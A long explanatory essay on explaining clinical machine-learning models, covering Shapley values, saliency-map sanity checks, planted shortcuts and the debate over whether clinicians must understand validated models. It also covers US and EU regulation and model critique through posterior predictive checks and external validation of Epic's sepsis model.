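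The number of sets doubles with every added feature. The pneumonia model with 46 features would have about 70 trillion sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. SHAP, the best-known family of such methods, can be used with almost any model, and so can LIME. Lu, Swisher and colleagues (2023), in *On the importance of interpretable machine learning predictions*, see this as an advantage because developers can replace the model and keep their way of explaining it.

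Most models can't run with a feature missing, so a prediction from "age alone" needs substitute values for the oxygen level. The software usually takes these from a background group of other patients and averages the resulting predictions. The choice of group affects the contributions. If everyone in the group were the same age as this patient, the baseline would already be 20%. Age would then contribute nothing and oxygen 25 points, even though the patient, model and prediction were the same. A screen that shows only the contributions doesn't show which group the patient was compared with.

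### Contributions are not causes

The 15 points for age describe how the model's output changes when age is added to its inputs, not how much of the patient's risk age caused. In the pneumonia model, asthma would correctly receive a negative Shapley value, but that would not justify sending a patient with asthma home.

The values don't predict the effect of treatment either. If an oxygen mask brought the patient's reading back to normal, the model's prediction would fall from 45% to 20%, which is more than the 20 points attributed to oxygen in the explanation. Her actual risk might hardly change, because the mask raises the reading without treating the pneumonia.

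### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows how a scan would have to change for the model to give a different answer. For example, software might alter a brain scan classed as healthy until the model classes it as showing a tumour. Developers can then check whether the change looks like a tumour or like something irrelevant.

Most methods use a second neural network to generate the altered image. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that this explains one black box with another. A bright ring in the altered scan might matter to the classifier, or the generator might have learned to draw tumours that way.

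Kelly and colleagues' own method alters scans without using an image generator. For a scan the model classes as healthy, it finds the most similar scan classed as diseased and identifies a small set of pixels in that scan that is enough for the model to class it as diseased when everything else is covered. It then shifts the pixels in a small rectangle of the healthy scan towards those pixels' values, running the model after each step, and tries a larger rectangle if the prediction doesn't change. They tested the method on 560 brain images and 277 images of skin lesions, and report that the altered images changed the model's predictions and stayed closer to the originals than generated images did.

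A counterfactual is an altered version of a scan that changes the model's answer. The alteration need not look like real disease. If a slight, harmless-looking change turns "healthy" into "tumour", the developers have found a weakness in the model. However, a counterfactual does not show why the model gave its original answer, and a very different change to the same scan might also have changed that answer.

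### Similar cases

Example-based explanations give the clinician past cases to compare with the current one. The simplest method retrieves the training images whose internal representations in the network are closest to that of the new image. Another uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training case affected the model's prediction for the new case.

An explanation by similar cases shows which past patients the model treats as like the current one, or which of them shaped its prediction, but not how the patients are alike. A radiologist who sees two X-rays with a cloudy left lung will naturally assume the model matched them for the cloudiness, but it may have matched them because both came from a portable machine.

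### Faithful or merely plausible?

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used, and its plausibility is how right it looks to someone who knows the subject. A clinician at the bedside can judge only plausibility, because judging faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

A medically implausible explanation can be very useful if it is faithful to the model. For example, a heatmap that highlights a hospital's name in the corner of an X-ray correctly shows that the model has learned a shortcut. An explanation that looks medically right but does not reflect how the model made its prediction is more dangerous.

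When features are correlated, Shapley values can give credit to a feature the model never used. Suppose that urea and creatinine always rise together, and that a model uses only creatinine, which raises a patient's predicted risk from 10% to 30%. Some Shapley methods fill in a missing feature using patients who match on the features already included. Once urea is included, the matching patients all have high creatinine too, so the predicted risk rises to 30% before creatinine is added. The method therefore gives each feature 10 of the 20 points. A doctor would find this sensible because raised urea is a known danger sign in pneumonia, but the model never used urea. Filling in creatinine from patients at random would correctly give urea no credit, but it would mean running the model on combinations of values that no real patient has.

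In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) measured plausibility directly by comparing saliency maps with the eye movements of five radiologists reading chest X-rays. On one measure, Grad-CAM maps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched one another. This is good evidence that the maps resemble expert attention, but it can't show whether the network used those regions as a radiologist would.

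Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a simpler model built to explain an opaque one can never be known to be completely faithful. If it were, the original would no longer be opaque and the explanation would be unnecessary. This seems right for a full account of a model, but a faithful answer to a smaller question is still possible. In the chest X-ray network described above, the cells of the Grad-CAM grid, before negative values are set to zero, add up to the diagnosis score minus a constant, so the grid breaks that total down exactly by location. The map is still incomplete, but Afroogh and colleagues treat completeness as a separate property from faithfulness.

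Explanations of the same prediction can also disagree. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each method's map concentrated on the chest. For one network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well on this, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, while LIME's correlations with the other two were 0.06 to 0.45. The methods measure different things, so disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. But if a hospital shows clinicians only one map, the choice of method affects what they see.

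### Scrambling the network

A faithful explanation should change when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the new heatmaps with the originals. Randomizing the weights erased what the network had learned, so a heatmap that stayed the same could not be explaining that learning. They used ordinary photographs and small images of digits and clothing, not medical scans.

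Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when parts of the network were made random. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces the score back to the pixels, did not change however much of the network was random. Neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model. People find such outlines convincing because an object's edges are usually where they expect the evidence to be.

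A third group of methods gave mixed results. One of them, integrated gradients, adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of the model's layers. But when they took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost at once, a change that anyone judging by eye would have missed.

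In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit. The medical equivalent would be a heatmap that stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. It reports that the results depend on the images used. It repeats the test on images with two objects, only one of which determines the label, and Guided Backpropagation passes. The method may therefore have failed the original test partly because those images had a single obvious object, which left little else to mark. The original failure is still a good reason not to trust a map because of how it looks.

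Passing the scrambling test shows only that a map depends on what the network has learned. The Grad-CAM maps in Chapagai and colleagues' study passed easily, with a correlation of 0.03 between the original and scrambled versions for one network, but this did not make them useful for finding the network's mistakes.

### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven heatmap methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and a separate group marked the same X-rays to show how well radiologists agree. The researchers counted a hit when the heatmap's brightest point, or the point a radiologist chose, fell inside the reference outline. They scored the heatmaps only where the model had correctly detected the finding.

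Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the radiologists'. It did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, its hit rate was 66% lower. But when measured by the overlap between the marked areas, Grad-CAM beat the radiologists for two findings, both of them kinds of airless lung.

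The model detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.97, but the heatmap's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. The model may have recognised these patients partly by something else in the image, in which case the heatmap faithfully showed a problem with the model. Or the model may have used the device, and Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the model or Grad-CAM is at fault. Agreement with a radiologist's outline tests whether a heatmap is plausible, and is relevant to faithfulness only if the model really used the lesion.

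Chapagai and colleagues asked whether a heatmap can reveal that a particular prediction is wrong. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions. Depending on the network and site, between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false positives, so there were many errors on which to test the heatmaps.

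Each heatmap's score is the share of the heatmap that fell inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills 60% of an image and contains 90% of the heatmap, the score is 1.5. A score of 1 means the heatmap is no more concentrated inside the chest than outside it. The first network's median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong findings.

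At the training hospital, the heatmap score separated the network's correct findings from its wrong ones no better than chance (AUC 0.48), while the network's confidence reached 0.65. In Hanoi, findings were more likely to be correct when the heatmap was concentrated on the chest (AUC 0.62). A rule tuned at the training hospital treated such heatmaps as a sign of error, so it made error detection slightly worse in Hanoi. Adding the heatmap score to confidence never raised the AUC by more than about 0.01 for either network at any site.

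According to the researchers, a confident false positive comes from strong apparent evidence for the finding, which usually lies in the chest, as real evidence does. Their score is crude because a heatmap on the wrong lung still counts as being in the chest. A radiologist might notice that error, but the study didn't test how radiologists would use the maps.

Heatmaps may be more useful for showing changes across a whole group of patients. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* examined models that detect glaucoma from photographs of the back of the eye. On images from the researchers' own dataset, the maps for glaucoma mostly marked the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, as medical criteria would suggest. On images from other sources, the models were less accurate and the maps no longer matched those criteria. Chapagai and colleagues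 also found that heatmaps shifted between hospitals, but the direction varied with the clinical finding and the network, so a shift alone did not show that predictions had become less reliable.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly if they know what a model uses. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in the training data for this purpose. They trained networks to sort children's hand X-rays into five age groups. In some training sets they pasted a hospital tag onto every X-ray from the pre-puberty group, and in others they added a striped pattern or blurred the background instead. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

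To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, researchers added the shortcut to images that the network had placed in other groups. The network counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the group linked with it. A network counted as normal only if fewer than 10% switched.

They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity, on which they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

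| Comparison | Plain gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, tag in the image: similarity to a map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tag in the image: similarity to a map that marks only the tag | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| No tag in the image: similarity between the maps of the two networks | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the heatmap marks the tag when the network uses it. The second row is nearly as high, so the heatmap also marks the tag when the network ignores it. Someone who sees the tag highlighted therefore cannot tell whether the network uses it.

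The third row represents a developer who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at images without it. With Guided Backpropagation, the faulty network's maps closely resemble the normal network's. Plain gradients produce different maps for the two networks, but the developer has no normal network to compare against, and the map can't point to a tag that isn't in the image. For the blurred background, all the heatmap methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

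The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. The median rating for a model that relied on a shortcut was 4 with no explanation and fell only to 3 with any of three types of explanation. When the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts, the median fell to 2 only in the group that saw scores for how much the model depended on named concepts, including the shortcut.

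*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues, more hopefully, that some may be effective at detecting it. The two positions are partly compatible, because a program that compares thousands of maps from different networks might find a difference that no person would notice in a single map.

### Tests on foundation models

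Most of these tests used networks trained for a single task. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, and adapt it to a medical task. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* describes a model for three-dimensional scans built on one of these, DINOv2, and compares it with a conventional network. A radiologist who did not know which model had produced each map rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from the conventional network. Only 37 of these maps marked a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core. Maps of the DINOv2 model's attention, meaning the weight it gave to each part of the scan, located lesions better. This is again a test of plausibility, and it relied on one radiologist.

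Huang and colleagues looked for shortcuts in classifiers built on DINOv3, a newer model of the same family. They left DINOv3 unchanged and trained a readable stage on top of it, which learns 144 visual patterns and groups them into a small number of scales. For each diagnosis, the scales' contributions plus a constant add up exactly to the model's score. They then checked whether any scale was linked more strongly to how staff had taken the image than to a medical feature.

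A planted shortcut showed up on a single scale. Removing that scale raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on images where the shortcut pointed to the wrong diagnosis. In a public collection of chest X-rays, the check also flagged a real shortcut, the direction in which the beam passed through the patient. Staff usually take portable X-rays from the front and standard ones from the back, so the direction can act as a shortcut, just as the type of machine can.

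These results come from the method's own developers and concern an explanation built into the classifier, so they don't show that Grad-CAM or LIME would have found the same shortcuts. The check also depends on records of how the image was taken, so it would miss a shortcut that nobody recorded. The sum is exact from the 144 patterns onwards, but DINOv3 remains opaque, and the medical names for the scales often come from another model that matches images to clinical terms. The explanation could therefore report a scale's contribution to the score faithfully under a plausible but wrong name.

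## Must a clinician understand a model that has been shown to work?

If explanations of opaque models can mislead, a hospital might do better to demand proof that the model works instead. Several philosophers and doctors have argued for this, usually by comparing models with drugs. Their critics reply that a clinician who can't see why a model gave its answer can't use it responsibly, however well it did in tests.

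### The argument from drugs

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain how lithium steadies mood. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to defend opaque models. His argument runs roughly as follows:

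1. Medicine already relies on treatments whose mechanism nobody understands.
2. Doctors are justified in using them because trials have shown that patients who receive them do better.
3. An opaque model is like such a treatment, because researchers can measure how well it works without knowing how it works.
4. A model that has passed equally strict tests is therefore justified in the same way, and the clinician need not understand it.

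Medicine's bad experience with plausible explanations supports the second step. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed taking more tissue would stop the cancer from coming back. Trials later showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

London also warns that a less accurate model harms patients, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". His warning applies mainly to images, because readable models seem to lose little accuracy on tabular data.

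Defenders of the argument also reply that the pneumonia models were right about usual care, so the mistake in the asthma case would have been to use them for admissions. On this view, a hospital should use each model only for the decision researchers have tested it on. This is sound advice, but someone has to notice when a new decision differs from the tested one. In the pneumonia project, people noticed because they could read a rule. A trial of admissions guided by the model might also have exposed the problem, but only after sending some patients with asthma home.

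### Trusting the process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose a hospital has an opaque model that diagnoses skin cancer, and a second program that explains its diagnoses by the size, shape and colour of the mole. The doctor needs a reason to believe that the second program describes the first one correctly. If the second program is opaque too, she is no better off than before.

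They propose that a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this computational reliabilism, and list four signs of a reliable process:

- Developers have checked the program against known solutions and real data.
- Its results don't depend on some quirk of how they built it.
- It has a record of successes and failures in use.
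- Experts in the field have examined and approved it.

A doctor could then trust a program that calculates chemotherapy doses without being able to follow the calculation.

Their objection to explanations holds for post hoc methods but is much weaker for interpretable models. An additive model makes its prediction by adding up the contributions of its inputs, so the doctor needs no second program to describe them.

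Durán and Jongsma hold that a model's reliability justifies a doctor in believing its result. They call reliability "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on that result. For example, two doctors may both accept a warning that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis but disagree about treatment, and a more reliable warning would not settle their disagreement. One gives antibiotics at once for safety, while the other waits for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects.

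Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of this compelling but still saw reasons for fear. They pointed out that being justified in believing a result is different from being justified in acting on it. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, makes the more practical objection that Durán and Jongsma define a reliable system as one that is more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a very bad model could qualify. Until someone specifies how accurate and robust a medical model has to be, a hospital can't use the four signs to decide whether to buy one.

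### Where models differ from drugs

Grote's main objection to London is that evidence about a model applies less reliably in new settings than evidence about a drug. Researchers often assume that a drug will have much the same effect in ordinary practice as it had in a trial, provided the trial included the relevant groups of patients, though philosophers dispute how far this holds. But a model can do worse in another hospital in the same city. Grote cites a model for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during training but could not grade many photographs at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

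Epic's sepsis model is another example, since it needed very different alert thresholds at Michigan and Emory. Even with a flawless trial at Emory, Michigan would not have known where to set its alerts. Durán and Jongsma accept the general point, and note that Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, differed in reliability between a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen.

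Models also change. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule as it did in the trials, but a company can retrain its model and sell it under the same name. Studies of the first version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, provide little evidence about how well the second works.

Another difference is that a drug acts on the body whatever the doctor thinks of it, while a prediction has no effect until somebody acts on it. A study of a model's accuracy is therefore more like a laboratory study of a drug than a clinical trial. London would probably agree, since Grote says he insists that evaluations measure patients' outcomes as well as predictive performance.

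These differences weaken the third step of the argument. They show that hospitals have to test each version locally, with clinicians using it, and keep testing it, but not that clinicians must understand the model. Such testing is expensive, and between tests clinicians are the people most likely to notice something going wrong. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, give clinicians this monitoring role and prefer to compare the model to an X-ray machine, which only trained specialists may operate because the operator has to know how it can fail. On this comparison, a clinician needs to know a model's typical failures, which is less than knowing how it computes each answer.

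### What understanding is supposed to add

A common argument is that people can find bias more easily in a model they can read. Grote agrees that opacity makes it harder to check whether a model relies on shortcuts, although he thinks transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in other settings. But this argument mostly concerns developers and auditors. A doctor who understood every term of the cost model might still have missed its bias.

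Showing doctors the reasons for a prediction can increase their responsibility for acting on it, which is fair only if they have the time and knowledge to judge those reasons. Suppose a model rates a patient with pneumonia as low risk, the doctor sends her home, and she dies. If the screen showed that asthma had lowered her estimated risk, a court might ask why the doctor overlooked an obvious mistake. If it showed only "low risk", more of the blame would seem to belong to the developer or the hospital.

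Durán and Jongsma think doctors can be responsible without such reasons. Doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, although few could fully explain how one works. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) argues instead that clinicians must be able to understand the evidence they rely on, because they have to fit the model's output into everything else they know about the patient and defend the resulting judgement.

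Holm's case for requiring explanations is strongest for decisions that doctor and patient make together. He borrows an example in which an opaque model ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her that the model is accurate and list the side effects, but can't say why this treatment is likely to work better than the others. Holm concludes that such shared decisions require an explanation, though he allows that a doctor may sometimes defer to a well-tested model in other decisions.

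The patient in the example lacks important information, but a post hoc explanation might not provide it. A list of feature contributions could show her that her age and the size of her tumour raised the score for surgery. But she wants to know how women like her fare with and without the operation, which requires evidence about the treatments, ideally from trials. Durán and Jongsma suggest that a system should show several suitable treatments with their risks, so that the patient can choose according to her own values. In their view, the danger to her autonomy comes from being shown only one option, whether or not the model is opaque.

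Patients may care less about explanations than ethicists do. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of two citizens' juries, whose members were less inclined to favor interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

### A less accurate model may do more good

Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretability because it affects how clinicians use a model's advice. They point out that better accuracy doesn't guarantee better outcomes, because a doctor may ignore even a very accurate model. Experts are especially likely to do this, particularly when they find the model opaque or have seen it make a mistake. Some users also care less about accuracy than developers assume. In a study the paper cites, one user said that a tool for marking suspicious areas of a slide didn't have to be very accurate, since the pathologist would examine those areas anyway.

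A less accurate model could lead to more correct decisions if doctors follow it more often. In an invented example, doctors working alone make the correct decision for 80 of 100 patients. An opaque model is correct for 92, but the doctors follow it for only half the patients and use their own judgement for the rest. A readable model is correct for 88, and they follow it for 90% of patients. If the doctors are equally likely to follow correct and incorrect advice, they make about 86 correct decisions with the opaque model and 87 with the readable one.

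The readable model does better here only because doctors follow it more often, including when it is wrong. They are no better at spotting its errors. If the hospital could persuade them to follow the opaque model just as often, they would make about 91 correct decisions. So the argument is a good reason for developers to build models that doctors will use, but it doesn't yet show that understanding improves a doctor's judgement. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that a less accurate, more interpretable model may do more good in some cases, and they don't want to ban opaque models.

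### Grote's doubts about simplicity

Grote also wants interpretable models but criticises the preference for simple ones. He distinguishes a strong version of this view, which favours regressions and decision trees, from a moderate one, which favours adding readable parts to a neural network. He thinks the strong version is often unrealistic because regressions and trees are unlikely to match the performance of neural networks on images.

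His example of the moderate version is a model by Barnett and colleagues that predicts whether a breast lesion on a mammogram is malignant. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions on some of the training images, and the network learned typical examples from them. For a new patient, it highlights the relevant region and compares it with those examples, much as a radiologist might compare a new case with remembered ones. The radiologists in the study had an AUC of 0.91, and the model's was about 0.07 lower.

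Grote's description of this as coming close to the radiologists is generous. In the 2015 comparison, the best and worst methods differed by only 0.015 on the pneumonia data. He acknowledges that nobody knows how the model compares with an unconstrained network, or whether it helps clinicians make fewer mistakes.

He still prefers a model that people understand reasonably well and that performs steadily across hospitals to one that does brilliantly under some conditions and fails badly under others. He admits that the choice may come down to values. His preference also assumes that interpretable models are steadier, which the mammogram study didn't establish.

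### Validation in place of explanation

Some critics accept that opaque models raise special problems but deny that post hoc explanations can solve them. Holm quotes a 2021 article by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. They want developers and hospitals to test models thoroughly in many populations and show that patients do better and that marginalised groups don't lose out. They think explanations are useful for developing and auditing models, but not for justifying a decision about one patient. The same year, Babic and colleagues also told clinicians to be wary of post hoc explanations and to look at a model's safety and effectiveness. Grote counts them among the supporters of models that are interpretable by design.

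The argument against explaining individual decisions is that the clinician has to supply part of the explanation herself. A heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced the model's output, so she assumes the model used the features she would have looked for there and takes this as agreement with her own judgment. Her confidence rises, although she has learned very little about why the model gave its answer.

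Hatherley and colleagues, who defend interpretability, add that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a judgement does not by itself justify it. Explaining a judgement means saying how someone reached it, while justifying it means showing that it is a good one. For example, "Her risk is low because she has asthma" could correctly explain a prediction but be a terrible reason for sending a patient home.

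In one of several published replies defending post hoc explanation, Holm suggests adding text to a heatmap to say which features mattered. This would supply what the heatmap leaves out only if the text were faithful to the model, and a fluent sentence naming the wrong feature could mislead readers more than a vague red patch. Holm also compares explanations with the ideal gas law, which helps people understand real gases despite leaving out a great deal about them. The comparison shows that a simplified account can still explain. However, scientists know fairly well when the gas law fails, and Holm concedes that explanation methods have yet to meet that standard.

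Cinà and colleagues argue that the objection applies mainly to images. A highlighted patch of pixels has no fixed meaning, but a blood glucose level does, so a clinician who learns that a prediction rested on glucose and body mass index can consider whether that makes sense. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, likewise note that the form of an explanation depends on the type of data and the setting. This reply is good but incomplete, because the glucose level could still be a proxy for something else, as a missing urea result was in the pneumonia data.

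Cinà and colleagues also argue that nobody has to choose between explanation and validation. They say that researchers often misuse p-values, yet nobody proposes abandoning significance tests, and the remedy is better training. They add that developers discard most models before any trial because explanations show them to be clinically implausible. They give no figures for this claim, and it supports explanations for developers, which their opponents already accept. They would decide case by case whether clinicians need explanations. A program that speeds up image reconstruction may need no explanation, while one that predicts complications might need one if the doctor will discuss the risks with the patient.

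### What American law asks for

Since 2016, American law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for devices. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software must meet four criteria to be excluded. One rules out software that analyses medical images. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* sets out another, that the software must be intended to let a professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

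FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January with the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to the law firm Frier Levitt, FDA recommends that, to meet the criterion on independent review, the software or its labelling state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm.

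The January revision also changed how FDA treats urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now considers urgency under the criterion on independent review, because a professional may not have time to review anything. The National Law Review adds that the agency will consider how automated the software is. Covington points out that FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. Responding to a sepsis alert seems likely to qualify.

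The criterion asks for less than it may appear to:

- It doesn't ban opaque models. Software that fails it loses the exemption, and its maker has to follow the rules for devices.
- It doesn't require image-analysis software to explain itself, since such software can't have the exemption anyway.
- It concerns what the software is intended to let a professional do. Its wording doesn't require evidence that professionals actually review the basis or catch mistakes when they do.

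The guidance doesn't single out machine learning either. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the 6 January version never specifically mentioned artificial intelligence, although the head of FDA had presented the guidance as a way to promote innovation in AI.

The exemption also means that if a professional can review the basis of a model's recommendation, the regulator relies on her to check the model instead of doing so itself. That is reasonable if clinicians are good at this review, but risky otherwise.

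### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act addresses the same concern in two articles on high-risk systems. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires them to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it.

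Neither article requires an interpretable model or names a method of explanation. Article 13 requires information that helps explain an output, but only where applicable. Article 14 requires a design that lets people stay alert to overreliance, but sets no test of whether they do. A developer could satisfy much of both articles with good documentation, training and a way to overrule the model, which is fairly close to what Durán and Jongsma recommend.

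These duties don't yet apply to clinical models. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that control access to essential services, must comply from 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028.

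The rules for devices may change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), written before the amendment became law, describes a separate proposal from the European Commission to make medical device law the primary framework for these products.

### Will clinicians notice a bad reason?

Much of this disagreement depends on the factual question of whether clinicians who can see a model's reasons will notice when those reasons are wrong. Holm, Cinà and colleagues, and the American criterion all rely to some degree on the premise that they will. If so, understanding offers protection that no earlier trial could, because clinicians can catch an error in the case of the patient they are treating. Otherwise, the reasons add little to validation, and a persuasive one could make a wrong prediction harder to reject.

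The premise is easy to believe in the asthma case. It is much less obvious for a heatmap over the correct part of a lung, or for a list of six sensible-looking contributions to a risk score that is 20 points too high. Grote cites studies in which faulty advice misled clinicians, and research suggesting that people struggle to spot errors even in fairly simple models because they have too much information to take in. In 2023 he knew of no study testing whether explanations help medical professionals in realistic clinical settings.

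## How is a clinical model critiqued before and during use?

Interpretable and opaque models both need critique, because some faults only show up when someone tests the model on hundreds of patients.

### A cycle of testing

A critique starts with one of the model's assumptions. The critic works out what the data should look like if the assumption is true, then compares this with real data. If the two don't match, the developers change the model or restrict where hospitals may use it. They then test the new version, because a repair can introduce new faults.

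For example, a network that detects pneumonia on X-rays is supposed to respond to the lungs. If it does, covering the letter in the corner that marks the patient's left or right side should hardly affect its output. If the predicted risk changes a lot, the developers might retrain the network on images without the letter. They would then have to check what the network uses instead.

The idea of criticizing a model comes from statistics. In a 1980 paper, the British statistician George Box described scientific work as alternating between estimation and criticism. Estimation means finding the parameter values that best fit an assumed form of model, and criticism means checking whether that form is adequate. For example, software can fit the best straight line to points that lie on a curve, but the fitted slope won't show that a line was the wrong choice. Training a machine learning model is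 estimation in this sense, so criticism has to be done separately.

### Simulating data from the model

One standard tool is the posterior predictive check, which the statistician Donald Rubin described in 1984. If a model is right, data simulated from it should resemble the real data. Suppose a model estimates the risk of death for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 died. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The check goes as follows:

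1. Fit the model in a way that gives a range of plausible values for each parameter, with a probability for each. Statisticians call this the posterior distribution.
2. Draw one set of parameter values from that distribution.
3. Use these values to calculate each patient's risk, and simulate whether the patient dies. A patient with a 10% risk dies in about one simulation in ten.
4. Calculate a summary of the simulated outcomes, such as the total number of deaths.
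5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 perhaps 1,000 times.
6. See where the real figure falls among the simulated ones.

The result is often written as a probability:

p = P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y)

Here y is the real set of outcomes, y_rep is a simulated set, and T is the chosen summary. A value of p close to 0 or 1 means the model would rarely produce data like the real data.

In this example, about half the simulations have more than 100 deaths and about half have fewer, so the model passes. This means very little, because fitting an ordinary logistic regression with a baseline term forces the total predicted deaths in its training data to equal the number that occurred. A critic has to choose a summary that the fitting does not force to match.

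### A subgroup check

One such summary is the number of deaths in part of the population. The same 1,000 patients might divide like this:

| Group | Patients | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 800 | 88 (11%) | 70 (9%) |
| Smaller group | 200 | 12 (6%) | 30 (15%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |

The model predicts 18 too many deaths in one group and 18 too few in the other, so the errors cancel in the total. It also predicts a higher risk for the safer group. A hospital that offered extra monitoring to groups with a predicted risk above 10% would monitor the safer group instead of the riskier one.

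Chance is a poor explanation for the 30 deaths in the smaller group. If each patient in that group had a 6% risk, more than 95% of simulations would produce between 6 and 19 deaths, and 30 would almost never occur. The evidence against chance is weaker in the larger group, where about 2% of simulations would produce 70 deaths or fewer.

Critics can divide patients by age, sex, race, ward, type of scanner or whether a test result is missing. The more groups they try, the more false alarms they get. Someone who checks 20 groups with a test that wrongly raises the alarm 5% of the time should expect one false alarm even if the model is perfect. In small groups, real errors can go unnoticed. With 20 patients at a predicted risk of 6%, three or more deaths would occur by chance about one time in nine, so a real death rate of 15% could easily be missed. Naming the important groups in advance and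 confirming any surprise in new patients help guard against false alarms, but only more data helps with missed errors in small groups.

The choice of measure matters too. In a 2026 study of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Wong and colleagues compared its AUC across groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major departures from that pattern. The result is reassuring about how the model ranks patients within each group, but a subgroup audit should also check calibration.

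### The sepsis model at a new hospital

External validation tests a model on patients from a hospital whose data were not used to develop it. Epic built the first version of its sepsis model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 past hospital stays at the University of Michigan, after hundreds of hospitals had already installed it.

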